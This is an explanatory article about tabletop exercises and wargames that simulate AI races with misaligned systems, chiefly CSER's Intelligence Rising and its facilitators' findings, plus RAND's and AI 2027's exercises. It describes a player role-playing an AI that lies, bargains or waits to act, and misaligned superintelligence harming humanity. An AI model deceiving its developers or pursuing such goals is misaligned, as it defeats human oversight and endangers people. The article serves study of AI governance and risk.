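# Tabletop exercises and strategy games about AI races with misaligned systems

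## What a tabletop exercise about an AI race is

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation, usually a few hours long, in which people take roles and decide how to act as a scenario unfolds. Soldiers, emergency planners and businesses have long used similar games to rehearse crises. Since 2017, researchers at universities, think tanks and small nonprofits have applied the format to the development of advanced AI. Participants play presidents, ministers and heads of AI companies, and in some versions one of them plays the AI itself. Each side tries to build the most capable system before its rivals do. At some point the players may learn that their system does not have the goals its makers intended, and they must decide how to respond.

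### Exercises, wargames and the people who run them

In emergency planning, "tabletop exercise" has a fairly narrow meaning. According to the *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), players talk through a scripted scenario in an informal, low-pressure setting, without moving any real equipment. A facilitator reports events in the scenario, asks questions and guides the players toward sound decisions. The players normally discuss their own jobs, and the planners hope to find gaps in existing plans.

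A wargame is one of a wider family of activities in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict or competition and face the consequences. The word used to have a more military meaning. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Definitions* includes the US joint doctrine of 2006, which required a military operation with two or more opposing forces, and a looser 2007 definition by the wargaming author Peter Perla, which required only one human player. NATO's *Wargaming Handbook* covers any conflict or competition, provided there are players who make decisions, some friction that gets in their way (a thinking opponent, scarce money, bad information), and results to which they must respond. It also distinguishes wargames from exercises, because an exercise usually checks how well people follow their training and plans, while a wargame encourages them to depart from both. An AI race offers few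 settled procedures to rehearse, so most games about one are wargames by NATO's test, even though their organisers tend to call them tabletop exercises.

Adjudication is deciding what happens as a result of the players' actions. Suppose a player who runs an AI company announces a three-month pause to study a worrying test result. Adjudication determines whether the rival company catches up in those months, whether the investors stay, and whether the engineers find the fault. An expert or a panel can judge the outcome, or the players can argue until they agree on the likely result, which is how a "matrix" game works. A computer model can also calculate it, or written rules can fix in advance what each action leads to, with or without dice. NATO expects most games to mix judgement with rules. Large wargames often have a white cell, a group that only adjudicates and plays for no side. In small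 games the facilitator usually adjudicates alongside their other duties.

The choice between a facilitator's judgment and fixed rules affects how much anyone can learn from the result. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox helped develop early AI games, and their paper *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020) concedes that outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", meaning his own picture of how AI and politics work. Fixed rules make outcomes depend on the designers' beliefs about AI instead, but those beliefs are at least the same for every group of players.

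These games also vary widely in size. The smallest are decision games, which consist of a short briefing, one or a few choices, and a conversation about why people chose as they did. Elizabeth Bartels, co-director of the Center for Gaming at RAND, a US policy research institute, describes classroom "mini-games" of this type that last 10 to 15 minutes, often with two one-player teams and a single decision from a fixed list. They are inexpensive to run but leave players little room to bring in their own understanding of the subject.

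A tabletop exercise takes about an afternoon. CISA's templates allow four hours of play and assume at least three months of preparation, though one facilitator can handle a room of 25 to 30 people. A full-scale wargame may fill several days and needs a staff. NATO's list of roles includes a sponsor, a director, designers, developers who playtest the rules, a facilitator for every room and one or two analysts for every team of players. The extra time and staff let a wargame include details such as budgets, forces and supply lines, which a four-hour discussion has to skip. They also make it expensive to repeat the game with another group of players, who might choose differently. Most games about AI races fall between the two in size and are small enough to run dozens of times.

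### Games that teach and games that gather evidence

Bartels divides games for policy research by purpose, and her four categories fit AI games reasonably well.

- **System exploration** draws out how players think a problem hangs together, for example who in Washington could actually stop a company from training a new model.
- **Alternative conditions** games run the same situation with something changed and compare what people decide.
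- **Innovation** games look for options that nobody has yet thought of.
- **Evaluation** games judge an existing plan against a standard.

Most games about AI races are system exploration, even if their organisers also have other aims. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, comes closest to the alternative-conditions type when it runs games with one government changed. Evaluation is the most doubtful use. According to NATO authors, a wargame cannot validate a plan by itself, because no two playings are alike and a game shows what could happen but not how likely it is.

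These games can also be divided, more simply, into learning games and analytic games. A learning game benefits its players, who practise making hard choices and see what follows. An analytic game benefits the people who study the players' choices, so it needs a research question and a plan for recording data before play begins. According to NATO, most games contain some of each.

Mixing purposes causes trouble when organisers later treat a teaching game as evidence. *Intelligence Rising*, by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, describes the best-documented AI race game and gives it three functions. The first is to make radically transformative AI (RTAI), meaning AI that changes society broadly and practically irreversibly, feel more plausible to policy staff and students. The others are to teach them lessons from AI governance research and to let researchers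 study how they think about the subject. The first two aims interfere with the third, because a session designed to make people take a danger seriously is a poor way to measure how seriously they would have taken it unprompted. Bartels has a related worry that role-playing games in classrooms may strongly reinforce wrong lessons, and she recommends a discussion afterwards to correct them.

### Why combine a race with misalignment

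An AI race is a competition in which companies or states each try to reach a more advanced level of AI before their rivals do. A company that gets there first expects customers and investment, a government expects military and economic power, and either may fear a rival's lead more than it values its own. Game designers most often set the United States against China, with the companies inside each country competing as well. Two developers can end up racing even when both would prefer to go slowly, if neither can see what the other is doing or if neither believes the other's promises.

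An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. This can happen because developers do not write a modern system's goals into it directly. They train it, using an automatic process that adjusts the numbers that make up the model until its behaviour scores well. A system that scores well may have learned the intended goal, or a different goal that produced the same behaviour during training, and the two can look identical from outside. A weak misaligned system is a nuisance, but one far more capable than people could do much greater harm. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) states that a superintelligent system that does not share humanity's interests may begin a process of relentless optimisation that, slowly or quickly, leaves the planet uninhabitable for humans.

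Each of these is a familiar subject for a game. Together they give a developer an incentive to refuse safety delays that would benefit the world. Suppose a delay for safety work sets a developer back by an amount C and lowers the probability of a catastrophe by d. If the developer would lose L in the catastrophe, the delay benefits it only when d × L is greater than C. If everyone together would lose a much larger amount, T, the world gains whenever d × T is greater than C. So when C falls between d × L and d × T, the world would want the delay and the developer would refuse it. Timing adds to the problem, because the developer gives up C immediately and can see the loss, while d is a guess about the future. And d shrinks toward zero if a rival is going to build the same dangerous system anyway.

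There is an obvious objection, which is that a catastrophe bad enough to kill everyone kills the developer too, so L is hardly small. This is right, and it is the reason that caution is not hopeless even among selfish players. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper that models the race mathematically, reaches a similar place: once the model includes accumulating shared risks such as misalignment, conditions for cooperation can appear. But a modeller has to write the risk into the payoffs. People around a table must first decide whether they believe in it, on the strength of an ambiguous test result or one worried scientist, while the rival team confers in the next room. No equation settles that for them, and this is what a role-play can add. (Whether they would decide the same way in office is a separate and much harder question.)

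### From a three-person role-play to RAND's crisis rooms

Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, and his colleagues trace serious wargames to Prussia in the late eighteenth century. They note that by 2020 people had taken up role-play in business, medicine and politics, but not in research on AI futures. Avin surveyed how people imagine AI futures, from novels to expert polls, and concluded that there was an unmet need for realistic and engaging role-play about AI. He says the survey led directly to the game Intelligence Rising. According to CSER's history of the game, an earlier inspiration was a three-person role-play about the future of AI that ended badly. Avin joined it in 2017 while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

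He and his collaborators then ran free-form games in which players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. Each turn stood for a year or two, and the facilitator decided what happened. To keep play realistic but not timid, the organisers suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely. By 2020 the team had run over 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. In one, three players took the roles of the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. That game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a mostly contented public living on a universal basic income and other social services, and a Chinese plan for a small city on Mars. Sources had also told the *New York Times* that somebody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can, and the sources' confidence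 that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

Avin and colleagues found that the freedom of the format made it hard to compare scenarios and identify patterns, so they assigned eight roles, drawn from the American and Chinese governments and the companies Alphabet and Tencent, and tied AI research to a technology tree and dice. This grew into Intelligence Rising, which the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen since 2022. A typical session now has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years, the longest record of play in the field.

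Interest outside that group grew gradually. The *Tabletop exercises* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists a game session on AI safety from March 2022 and an October 2024 post titled "It is time to start war gaming for AGI". In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of an American company and a Chinese rival racing toward superhuman AI, and its tabletop exercise puts players in much the same situation.

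RAND's games came from the separate tradition of national security planning and borrowed the name of RAND's "Day After" exercise, a format that RAND Europe dates to the 1990s. In October 2025 RAND published two after-action reports, the organisers' accounts of what players did and said. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads the players through a crisis that is also a sign of progress toward transformative AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs in which the players formed a simulated Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president.

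*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten later exercises in the series, with 119 participants. Their scenario, a pandemic from an AI-generated virus, concerns people misusing AI rather than a race or a misaligned system. RAND now says on its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page that it has run hundreds of such simulations.

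The main exercises differ most in how they represent the AI. In some, a person plays the AI and can lie, bargain or wait for a better moment. Intelligence Rising uses a dice roll, called a safety check, to decide whether a deployed radically transformative AI (RTAI) system is safe. In RAND's sessions, the scenario's writers decide in advance what the AI does.

| Exercise | Who plays | Does anyone play the AI? | How outcomes are decided |
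|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form role-play (from 2018) | Players choose: heads of government, company chiefs, campaigners, UN or EU officials | Not among the usual roles | Facilitator's judgement, sometimes with random numbers |
| Intelligence Rising | Teams for the US and Chinese governments and for AI companies | No | Rules and dice, with the facilitator's judgement |
| AI 2027 exercise and its variants | Governments, AI companies and the AI | Yes | Mainly the facilitator's judgement |
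| RAND's Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots | Senior US officials in a simulated White House meeting | No | A script sets the events; players recommend a response |

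## Intelligence Rising: the rules and how a turn works

In Intelligence Rising, four teams play the US government, the Chinese government, and one technology company from each country. The companies are usually Alphabet and Tencent, though Microsoft and Baidu have also appeared. Each team normally has two or three people, who try to act as their organisation's leaders would. Over an afternoon, the teams play through roughly a decade of AI development. Each team tries to come out ahead of the others, but all of them lose if anyone deploys an RTAI system that turns out to be unsafe.

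The designers produced the first structured version of the game in a five-day workshop at Oxford in the late summer of 2019 and revised it at a second workshop in February 2020. The pandemic forced them online, and by April 2020 they were testing a version that ran on shared slides and a chat service. The core rules of that version stayed much the same through the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed, even after groups began meeting in person again in 2022. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes players around a table scattered with cards and dice.

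### What each team has to work with

Every team has four scores: hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slide deck that introduces the game to new players, explains what each is for. Teams use hard power for military action and soft power for persuasion in a broad sense, such as shaping public narratives, attracting researchers or getting a law passed. They use cyber power to hack others or defend themselves. They can spend their budget on hiring people or strengthening the other three scores. The scores are abstract, so a point of hard power doesn't stand for any particular number of ships.

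Each team also has some AI talent, which it spends on research. The word suggests people, but in the later versions it stands for researchers, data and computing power together. (A participant eventually asked for computing power to have rules of its own, and the designers added some.)

The 2019 version defined players' roles more specifically. Avin and colleagues gave each government a president and a defence chief, and each company a chief executive and a head of its AI lab. Each player received one sheet about their character and another about their organisation. Teammates could therefore disagree, for example if a chief executive wanted a product and the lab head wanted to do basic research.

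Players represent only four organisations, a small number given that AI affects the whole world. The designers had tried including others in the free-form years, but found that players who could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern those who did had few useful actions and rarely changed the outcome. Those are reasonable grounds for leaving out the United Nations, for example, but weaker grounds for leaving out start-ups, which appear in the game only as an outside shock. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that small companies, and not only giants like Alphabet, turned out to be driving much of the progress.

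### What happens in a turn

A turn stands for two years and takes about half an hour to play. The slides promise four to six turns, while CSER says that games often cover ten to fourteen years, so a session may run a little longer than the slides suggest. Each turn goes like this:

1. The teams plan in private and negotiate with one another.
2. Each team commits to two policy actions and assigns its AI talent, without knowing what the others have chosen.
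3. The facilitator resolves all the choices together, mostly with dice.
4. The facilitator tells the players what the world now looks like, changes the scores, and the next two years begin.

Policy actions are open-ended, so a government can propose a treaty, fund a laboratory, blockade an island or nationalise a company, and the facilitator has to work out what follows. The limit of two actions means that a president worried about Taiwan, unemployment, an election and AI safety can act on only two of them every two years.

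Each turn, a team can hide at most one of its two policy actions, and it can also hide its research. The facilitator resolves hidden choices privately. A company can therefore sign a safety pledge publicly and break it in the same turn, and the other teams will learn of the breach only if they spy.

For ordinary actions the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and each die has a one-in-three chance of success, which requires a 5 or a 6. In the 2020 rules a research project gets one die for each unit of talent the team assigns to it. The published rules do not give the number of successes a project needs, but if one is enough, the chance of success with n dice is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, or 0.33 with one die, 0.56 with two, 0.80 with four and 0.91 with six. Each added unit of talent then raises the chance by less than the one before, so a team that puts all its talent into one project gains little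 from the last few units.

In an invented example turn, Alphabet has six units of talent. It secretly puts four into a more advanced language model and two into safety research. In public, it launches a recruitment drive and lobbies Washington for lighter regulation. The Chinese government publicly proposes a treaty on autonomous weapons and secretly uses its cyber power to break into Alphabet's systems. The facilitator rolls four dice for the language model and gets 5, 3, 2 and 1, so the project succeeds. The break-in also succeeds. The facilitator announces the treaty proposal, then privately tells Alphabet about its breakthrough and the Chinese team what it has stolen. Alphabet doesn't learn of the theft, so it starts the next turn believing it has a lead.

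### The technology tree

Research follows a technology tree, a chart of possible AI advances that shows which must come before others. In the 2020 version, each box was a technology, and progress on boxes to the left unlocked those further right. Each technology had cards for the products and capabilities it made possible.

As the options multiplied, players had trouble choosing. Avin and colleagues saw them pick at random, settle quickly for something good enough, or pursue a single distant technology. The researchers thought this was partly a flaw in the game and partly realistic, since real AI research may also offer more opportunities than anyone can sensibly weigh.

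The online version cut the tree to two lanes with four levels. One lane covers language and world-modelling (systems that can represent how the world works). The other covers reinforcement learning (systems that learn by trial and error from rewards) in increasingly complex environments. The slides show three cards from the first level of the language lane. A general language model is basic research and earns its developer a point of talent. Prompt continuation is a product and earns a point of budget. Automated propaganda is a capability and earns a point of soft power.

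That point of talent gives a team that succeeds early more dice for its next project, which makes another success more likely. The designers had DeepMind in mind. In 2019, it seemed to them that a critical mass of good researchers there produced breakthroughs, which attracted more good researchers.

The fourth level leads to RTAI, which comes in two kinds. The first is AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals. The second is comprehensive AI services, the researcher Eric Drexler's idea that many specialised systems could together do what a general intelligence could do, without any one of them being an agent with broad goals of its own. Either kind counts for victory, and either can be unsafe.

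The tree also contains safety technologies. A team that wants them has to use talent that could have gone into the next level, leaving fewer dice for the race. Teams can divide the safety work between them, or hope that someone else will do it.

### Concerns, stability and elections

AI applications in the game have harmful side effects, which the online version calls "concerns". These are written into the game in advance, and players can spend actions to reduce them. The company that releases an application gets the points for it, but the damage affects everyone and governments usually have to deal with it. Governments therefore have to decide repeatedly how much to do about harm caused by their own national champions.

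Global stability, a shared score that starts at 7 out of 10, falls when damage is left unaddressed or when the United States and China commit hostile acts against each other. The 2020 version instead used "world chaos", a catch-all that also covered the possibility that excitement about AI would distract governments from problems like inequality and climate change. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a game in which stability had fallen to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. They say they designed the game so that companies outrun governments unless the governments act early, which means that when governments fall behind, the result is partly due to the design.

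The American team, unlike the Chinese team, faces a presidential election every second turn, which is every four years in the game. The facilitator rolls for the result but takes into account circumstances such as the economy, unrest over unemployment or attempted foreign interference. The same players then carry on as the new administration and may have to abandon a strategy they spent the last hour building.

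Nationalising a company is also harder for the US government. The facilitator can require an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power between the government and the company to represent a court fight. China's government can usually take over its national company without such obstacles. These rules reflect a view of the two political systems, and they make central control of AI easier for China from the start.

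### How to win, and how everyone loses

The first structured version had no formal victory conditions. The designers added them for the online game, and the slides list two ways for a team to win:

- One of its powers (hard, soft, cyber or budget) is three points above the next highest, and stays there for a full turn.
- It safely develops AGI or comprehensive AI services.

Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if anybody develops a transformative technology with insufficient safety measures.

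Under the first condition, a team can win without building RTAI. The full turn's wait gives the other teams two game years to respond, most obviously by attacking the leader, catching up, or gambling on RTAI. The slides list no victory shared by all four teams. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, although more than one team can reach safe RTAI on the last turn.

Players can still make agreements, which can be tested with an optional rule called the defection check. For example, if the United States and China sign a treaty to slow down and both companies join, the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or try to cheat, and indicates how easy cheating would be. Cheating is harder if players put more effort into verification, for instance by using some of their scarce actions on inspections. As a side effect, the check makes every signatory consider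 cheating, including teams that would never have thought of it.

### The safety check, step by step

The game reaches its crisis when a team has the research it needs for RTAI. In almost all of the 43 games, the facilitator then told the team that it could delay deployment because of safety concerns. A team that deploys has to pass a safety check.

The facilitator first considers how safe the system is likely to be. Safety technologies that the team has researched improve the odds, but a rival's secret research may not help, and neither may research that the team had no time to adapt to the new system. War worsens the odds because it can destroy safety research and gives everyone a reason to rush. The team then rolls. If several teams deploy in the same turn, each rolls for its own system, and if any system proves unsafe, the ending is bad for the whole world.

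More safety research improves a team's odds, but neither the slides nor Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the number the team must roll or how far each piece of research shifts it. Even when all sides had kept an agreement to wait until they could verify safety with very high confidence, the facilitator typically still rolled a die, to represent how hard it is to govern and secure such a system.

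The effect of separate rolls is easy to calculate. As an illustration, with numbers that do not come from the game, suppose that each system has a 0.8 chance of being safe. One deployment leaves the world with a 0.8 chance of a good ending. With two it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With three it is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

which is barely better than a coin toss, although each team on its own would have called its system probably safe. To get the overall chance back up to 0.8 with three deployments, each system would need to be about 93% safe.

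A careful team can do little about the risk from a careless one. If two teams' systems each have a 0.95 chance of being safe and a third team rushes out a system with a 0.5 chance, the chance that all three are safe is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.45. If a rival is about to deploy a system at 0.8, a team that deploys its own, also at 0.8, lowers the chance of a safe outcome from 0.8 to 0.64 but gains a chance of winning that it would not otherwise have.

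Multiplying the chances is correct only if each system's safety is independent of the others', which may not be true of real AI systems. Companies that train their systems in similar ways may well make the same mistake, so their systems would tend to be all safe or all unsafe. In the extreme case, three systems that each have a 0.8 chance of being safe also have a 0.8 chance of all being safe. If the leading labs have much in common, the rule probably exaggerates the danger of several labs finishing at about the same time. The rule is reasonable for labs that work in secret and solve the problem in different ways.

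### What the facilitator decides

The rules leave a lot to the facilitator, because most decisions are free-form policy actions. The three facilitators whose games Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed differed in small ways, such as how they resolved the nationalisation of a company. They also differed over how safe an advanced AI system was, which is the most important judgement in the game. A facilitator who thinks alignment is very hard will probably set a harder roll. A count of the games that ended in disaster would therefore partly reflect the facilitators' opinions.

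Several things limit this freedom. The facilitators passed on lessons to one another after games, which made them more consistent but also less independent as witnesses. In a debrief immediately after each free-form game, the facilitator revealed whatever had been secret, and players recorded any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved their actions. The later rules leave less to improvise because they have scores, fixed concerns and a simpler tree. CSER says that codifying the game made sessions more consistent and lowered the expertise needed to run one.

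### Why the game runs fast

RTAI normally arrives within a dozen or so game years. The designers chose a pace faster than their own median estimates because they wanted players to leave thinking that progress might be quicker than they had expected. They also wanted a setting that players could act out convincingly. Players can imagine a president and a rivalry with China a few years from now, but hardly anyone can play the politics of 2050. Avin and colleagues added that role-play works best for large, uncertain changes and that a faster game is more dramatic. They recognised that the fast pace built in an assumption that experts dispute, and said that they pointed this out to players in every debrief.

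By 2025 the designers had come to think that the speeded-up tree was closer to reality than their original expectations, which surprised and apparently displeased them. This is their impression of their own design, and it concerns the years up to 2024, so it lends some support to the early levels of the tree. It is not evidence that the fourth level will arrive on schedule, or that a dice roll is a good model of what happens when it does.

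### The policy tree

In 2023 the designers added a policy tree. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say only that it reflects how research on governing the most advanced AI has developed and consolidated, and they excluded every game that used it from their analysis. Like the technology tree, it presumably shows players which policies are available and which have to come first. That would help with a weakness of the earlier game, which gave governments no equivalent of the companies' chart of what to build next. It may also narrow what governments try, since players given a list tend to choose from it.

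## Intelligence Rising: what facilitators saw in 43 games

Most of what is known about how people play Intelligence Rising comes from three of its designers. Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play, and then pooled what they remembered. The result most relevant to misaligned AI is that no team about to deploy RTAI held it back because of an imminent safety concern. How strong this evidence is depends on how the three collected it and on who was playing.

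### How the facilitators collected their evidence

The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game. The form covered what had happened in the early, middle, late and final stages, and how strongly the game had featured each of eleven themes, such as espionage, military threats or competition for researchers. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, facilitators completed it for 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games.

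Alexander Saeri, the fourth author, who had not facilitated any of the games, ran the exercise that pooled the facilitators' memories. He first gave each facilitator their old forms to read. The three then worked alone, writing bullet-point answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the games had changed their views. Saeri put the answers on a shared online board as sticky notes, and the facilitators sorted them into named groups. They identified five insights for policymakers, twelve clusters of recurring behaviour and eight shifts in their own thinking.

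This is a sensible way to collect impressions from experienced people, but it doesn't produce counts. The article describes patterns as happening in "most games" or "quite a few games", and it leaves out the theme ratings from the 17 forms, which would have provided at least some numbers. Avin facilitated 20 of the games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, with some overlap. The list of games at the end of the article names a single facilitator for 33 of the 43. So for most games the evidence is what one person remembered, in some cases nearly four years later and often without a form to check it against.

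The authors designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they pushed its stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They also note that all three of them are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. Clients paid for 22 of the games, and the facilitators received a fixed fee for some of those, but the payments seem less worrying than the other sources of bias.

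### Who played

Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can and often worry about AI. Those sessions had 20 to 60 participants, who mostly didn't know one another. The other 38 games usually had 8 to 12 players and were for groups that already existed: seven university courses, seven think tanks or NGOs, six student groups, six training courses outside universities, four AI companies, three academic groups, two insurance companies and three classed as "other". The named categories don't include governments.

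The players knew more about AI than the general public did. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or AI governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. In a further 14, at least a couple of players worked or were training in these fields, so at least 39 games had players with some expertise. Most groups heard of the game by word of mouth. The facilitators ran 21 games in the UK, seven in the United States, six in continental Europe, one in Singapore and eight entirely online. They describe the typical audience as younger, more educated and more affluent.

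A group like this should, if anything, be more careful with a dangerous AI system than the executives and officials they were playing, so reckless play by them is more surprising. But they may have been acting out what they already believed about reckless executives.

### Theft and deception

Theft was one of the most common events in the games. Players stole the model weights of a rival's AI system or the research behind it, usually by hacking. Governments did this more often than companies. In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the Chinese government secretly breaks into Alphabet's systems to watch its research and copy the results. In another, the US government and Microsoft jointly hack Tencent's secret RTAI project. Some players used older methods, such as bribing Chinese nationals who worked at Western AI firms.

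Hacking mattered most near the end of the game. The facilitators found it surprisingly common for one side to lead in cyber power while the other led in AI research, so the leader in AI had the most to lose and the weaker defences. AI companies and governments sometimes pooled their cyber power to protect the research, but an attack could still succeed on a dice roll. Victims often learned on the last turn that a rival had stolen everything they had developed during the game. The two sides might then fight, negotiate in a hurry, or both deploy their systems and roll dice to determine whether they were safe.

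The facilitators also came to think that building up cyber power was more dangerous than building up troops, because players could see troops but not a secret hacking programme. Many players also seemed to feel that a cyberattack broke fewer norms than a military one.

Players on company teams spent much of the negotiation time telling governments, sometimes including the rival government, how important safety was, but they put most of their talent into reaching the next level of AI. They hurried to research the missing safety technologies only when RTAI was close, and they tried to get governments or other companies to share the work. In one example from the paper, Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to push AI capabilities further until all the safety research is done, but secretly keeps advancing them.

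This follows fairly directly from the rules, under which safety research uses up talent that a company needs for the race. The facilitators remark that deception should be expected in a game that is implicitly zero-sum. The rules do not explain why government teams did so little about it. Audits of AI companies were the obvious countermeasure, but governments rarely gave them priority, even though American companies often acted without their government's knowledge. Chinese companies deceived their government much less often.

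In almost every game, at least one team became a champion of AI safety, sometimes halfway through. Some of this advocacy was presumably sincere, but the facilitators couldn't tell how much came from the players' convictions and how much was a cynical attempt to gain soft power. Having a champion often helped but did not guarantee a good ending.

### Blocs, and attacks by the side that was losing

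The rules set up four separate teams, but most games ended up with two sides. Players for China and for Tencent or Baidu tended to spend most of their turns at the same table, planning together without being told to. The US government, by contrast, spent the early turns trying to persuade American companies to join forces, and often had to offer incentives such as friendly regulation. In quite a few games the companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources, and in others they refused.

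By the middle of the game the teams were setting up joint organisations, for example an American industry body for AI safety. Late in the game China often nationalised its company, while the United States more often formed a public-private partnership. These American partnerships often left the company to decide whether to deploy RTAI, with the government providing military protection. (Players nevertheless resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators weren't sure if this was realism or a failure of imagination, and cite the East India Company as a precedent.)

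In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it reaching RTAI. Typically, China and Tencent learned from published research or spying that Alphabet was close, then launched a joint cyber operation to halt or steal the project. The facilitators think players felt justified because, without a treaty, a rival's RTAI looked like a threat to their state's survival. Attacks could happen even if the leader had been careful about safety, but China was more likely to attack when two American companies were racing each other and ignoring safety.

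The attacks sometimes grew into wars, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that military conflict never improved the ending. This result is hard to interpret because the game's rules already make war worsen the odds at the safety check. How readily players started conflicts is more informative, because that was their choice.

Taiwan came up often because it makes most of the advanced chips that AI needs. In around a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions toward the island, and the Chinese military invaded to seize the chipmaker TSMC's factories. This set American companies back a long way. Short of an invasion, players could blockade the island or disrupt its exports, which slowed AI development without stopping it and made the two countries trust each other less.

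After running the games, all three facilitators were more worried about a war over AI and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They now see such agreements, in which each side promises not to interfere with the other's system of government, as critical to a good outcome when a single RTAI system comes to dominate. They say they don't know how to enforce one. Whoever gets RTAI first could break the promise, and checking compliance would require inspectors inside the most secret national security project in the world.

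### Governments that reacted late

Government teams mostly spent their actions on national advantage or on harms that had already appeared. While companies were automating large numbers of jobs or getting close to RTAI, some government players were still working on misinformation, data rules or autonomous weapons. The facilitators found that many government players struggled to come up with policies at all. Strong early action on AI safety also sometimes faded in later turns, as players felt they had dealt with the issue and moved on.

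Global stability nearly always fell as a result. The game's design partly explains this, but players could have acted early and seldom did. The limit of two actions a turn also held them back, whereas a real government has many departments that can work at the same time.

American elections made things worse. US teams often used their actions in the turn before an election to help the president's party win. AI decided an election in only a few games, and only near the end. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive, because other countries could no longer rely on American agreements, and tended to end badly for the world.

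That last pattern is more doubtful than most of the others. The same players had to switch from playing one president to another within minutes, and the facilitators say that even American citizens were not good at it. Only seven of the games took place in the United States. Portrayals of a new Republican president varied a lot from game to game, and the effect on the world depended on the portrayal. The authors interpret this variation as a sign of how uncertain American politics is, but it may equally show that the players didn't know how to play the part.

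### Agreements that came late and broke

Races between the United States and China often led to rushed negotiations in the last turns, which usually failed to find terms that satisfied both governments. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly. In those games, at least one party usually cheated, typically a team with a lot of research capacity. If the breach was discovered, it could end the agreement and start a cyber or military conflict in the last minutes of the game.

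Teams with a lot of talent have the most to gain from cheating, because they are the most likely to succeed before anybody notices. Their participation is also what makes a treaty worth having, so a treaty without serious verification fails to restrain the teams it most needs to restrain. The facilitators saw the best chances of a good ending when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several game years and then agreed to rigorous verification. They had seen this kind of cooperation in a handful of games, which left them somewhat optimistic.

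When no agreement held, several teams often reached RTAI together on the final turn, and each rolled for safety.

### Nobody waited at the last step

No team about to deploy RTAI delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all of the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues highlight this because the same players had spoken about the importance of safety while representing AI companies, and many knew the subject well from their own work.

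Some games ended before anybody reached RTAI, for example because one side had won an overwhelming lead in cyber power. In others, more than one team deployed, so the 43 games don't represent 43 separate refusals to wait. The article doesn't give the number of teams that faced the choice, the odds they thought they had, or what the facilitator told them about the danger. Players seem mostly to have been choosing whether to wait because a system might be unsafe, which is different from choosing after seeing evidence that the system is deceiving its developers.

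The rules also discourage waiting at that point. A turn lasts two game years, so the most natural delay is far longer than the few weeks or months a company might consider. A rival may be about to roll for its own system, and then a team that waits gives up its chance to win while the world runs a risk anyway. The decision also comes at the end of an afternoon, when people want to find out what happens. These reasons for the result have little to do with how seriously the players took alignment, though they don't show that the players were wrong about how a real company would act.

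The facilitators recall that players sometimes paused AI development before anybody had reached either kind of RTAI, to allow time to verify that the technology was safe. They say this frequently led to better outcomes and often prevented a catastrophe, although they describe such caution as "perhaps less realistic". They don't report how many games included a pause.

The better endings are not independent evidence that pausing works, because the facilitator, who decides how much safety research improves the roll, already believed that pausing was wise. Players who can agree on a pause are also probably cooperating in other ways, such as not attacking each other. Players never waited at the last step, but similar players were sometimes willing to stop earlier, when no team was one roll from victory and a rival that cheated would still need several game years to finish. This is a reason for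 a real agreement to set the stopping point well before the most dangerous system is ready.

### China as the careful player

Players representing the Chinese government tended to prioritize aligned AI. They assigned talent to safety research, or had Tencent do it, and raised safety with American companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues judge these players at least as diligent about safety as the US teams, and typically more responsible and predictable. In games that China won, the players had often reduced the safety risks as far as they could. The facilitators found the companies more irresponsible than either government, especially near the end of a game.

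Most of the players came from the United States and Europe, and many were much more confident playing Western organisations than Chinese ones. The facilitators doubt that this confidence made anyone's portrayal accurate, so the problem isn't confined to portrayals of China. Still, none of the listed games took place in China, and the finding is direct evidence of how mostly Western players imagine a Chinese government would behave.

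The rules also contribute to China's careful play. Its team can nationalise more easily and faces no elections, so it can keep to one plan for the whole game.

### One game from several points of view

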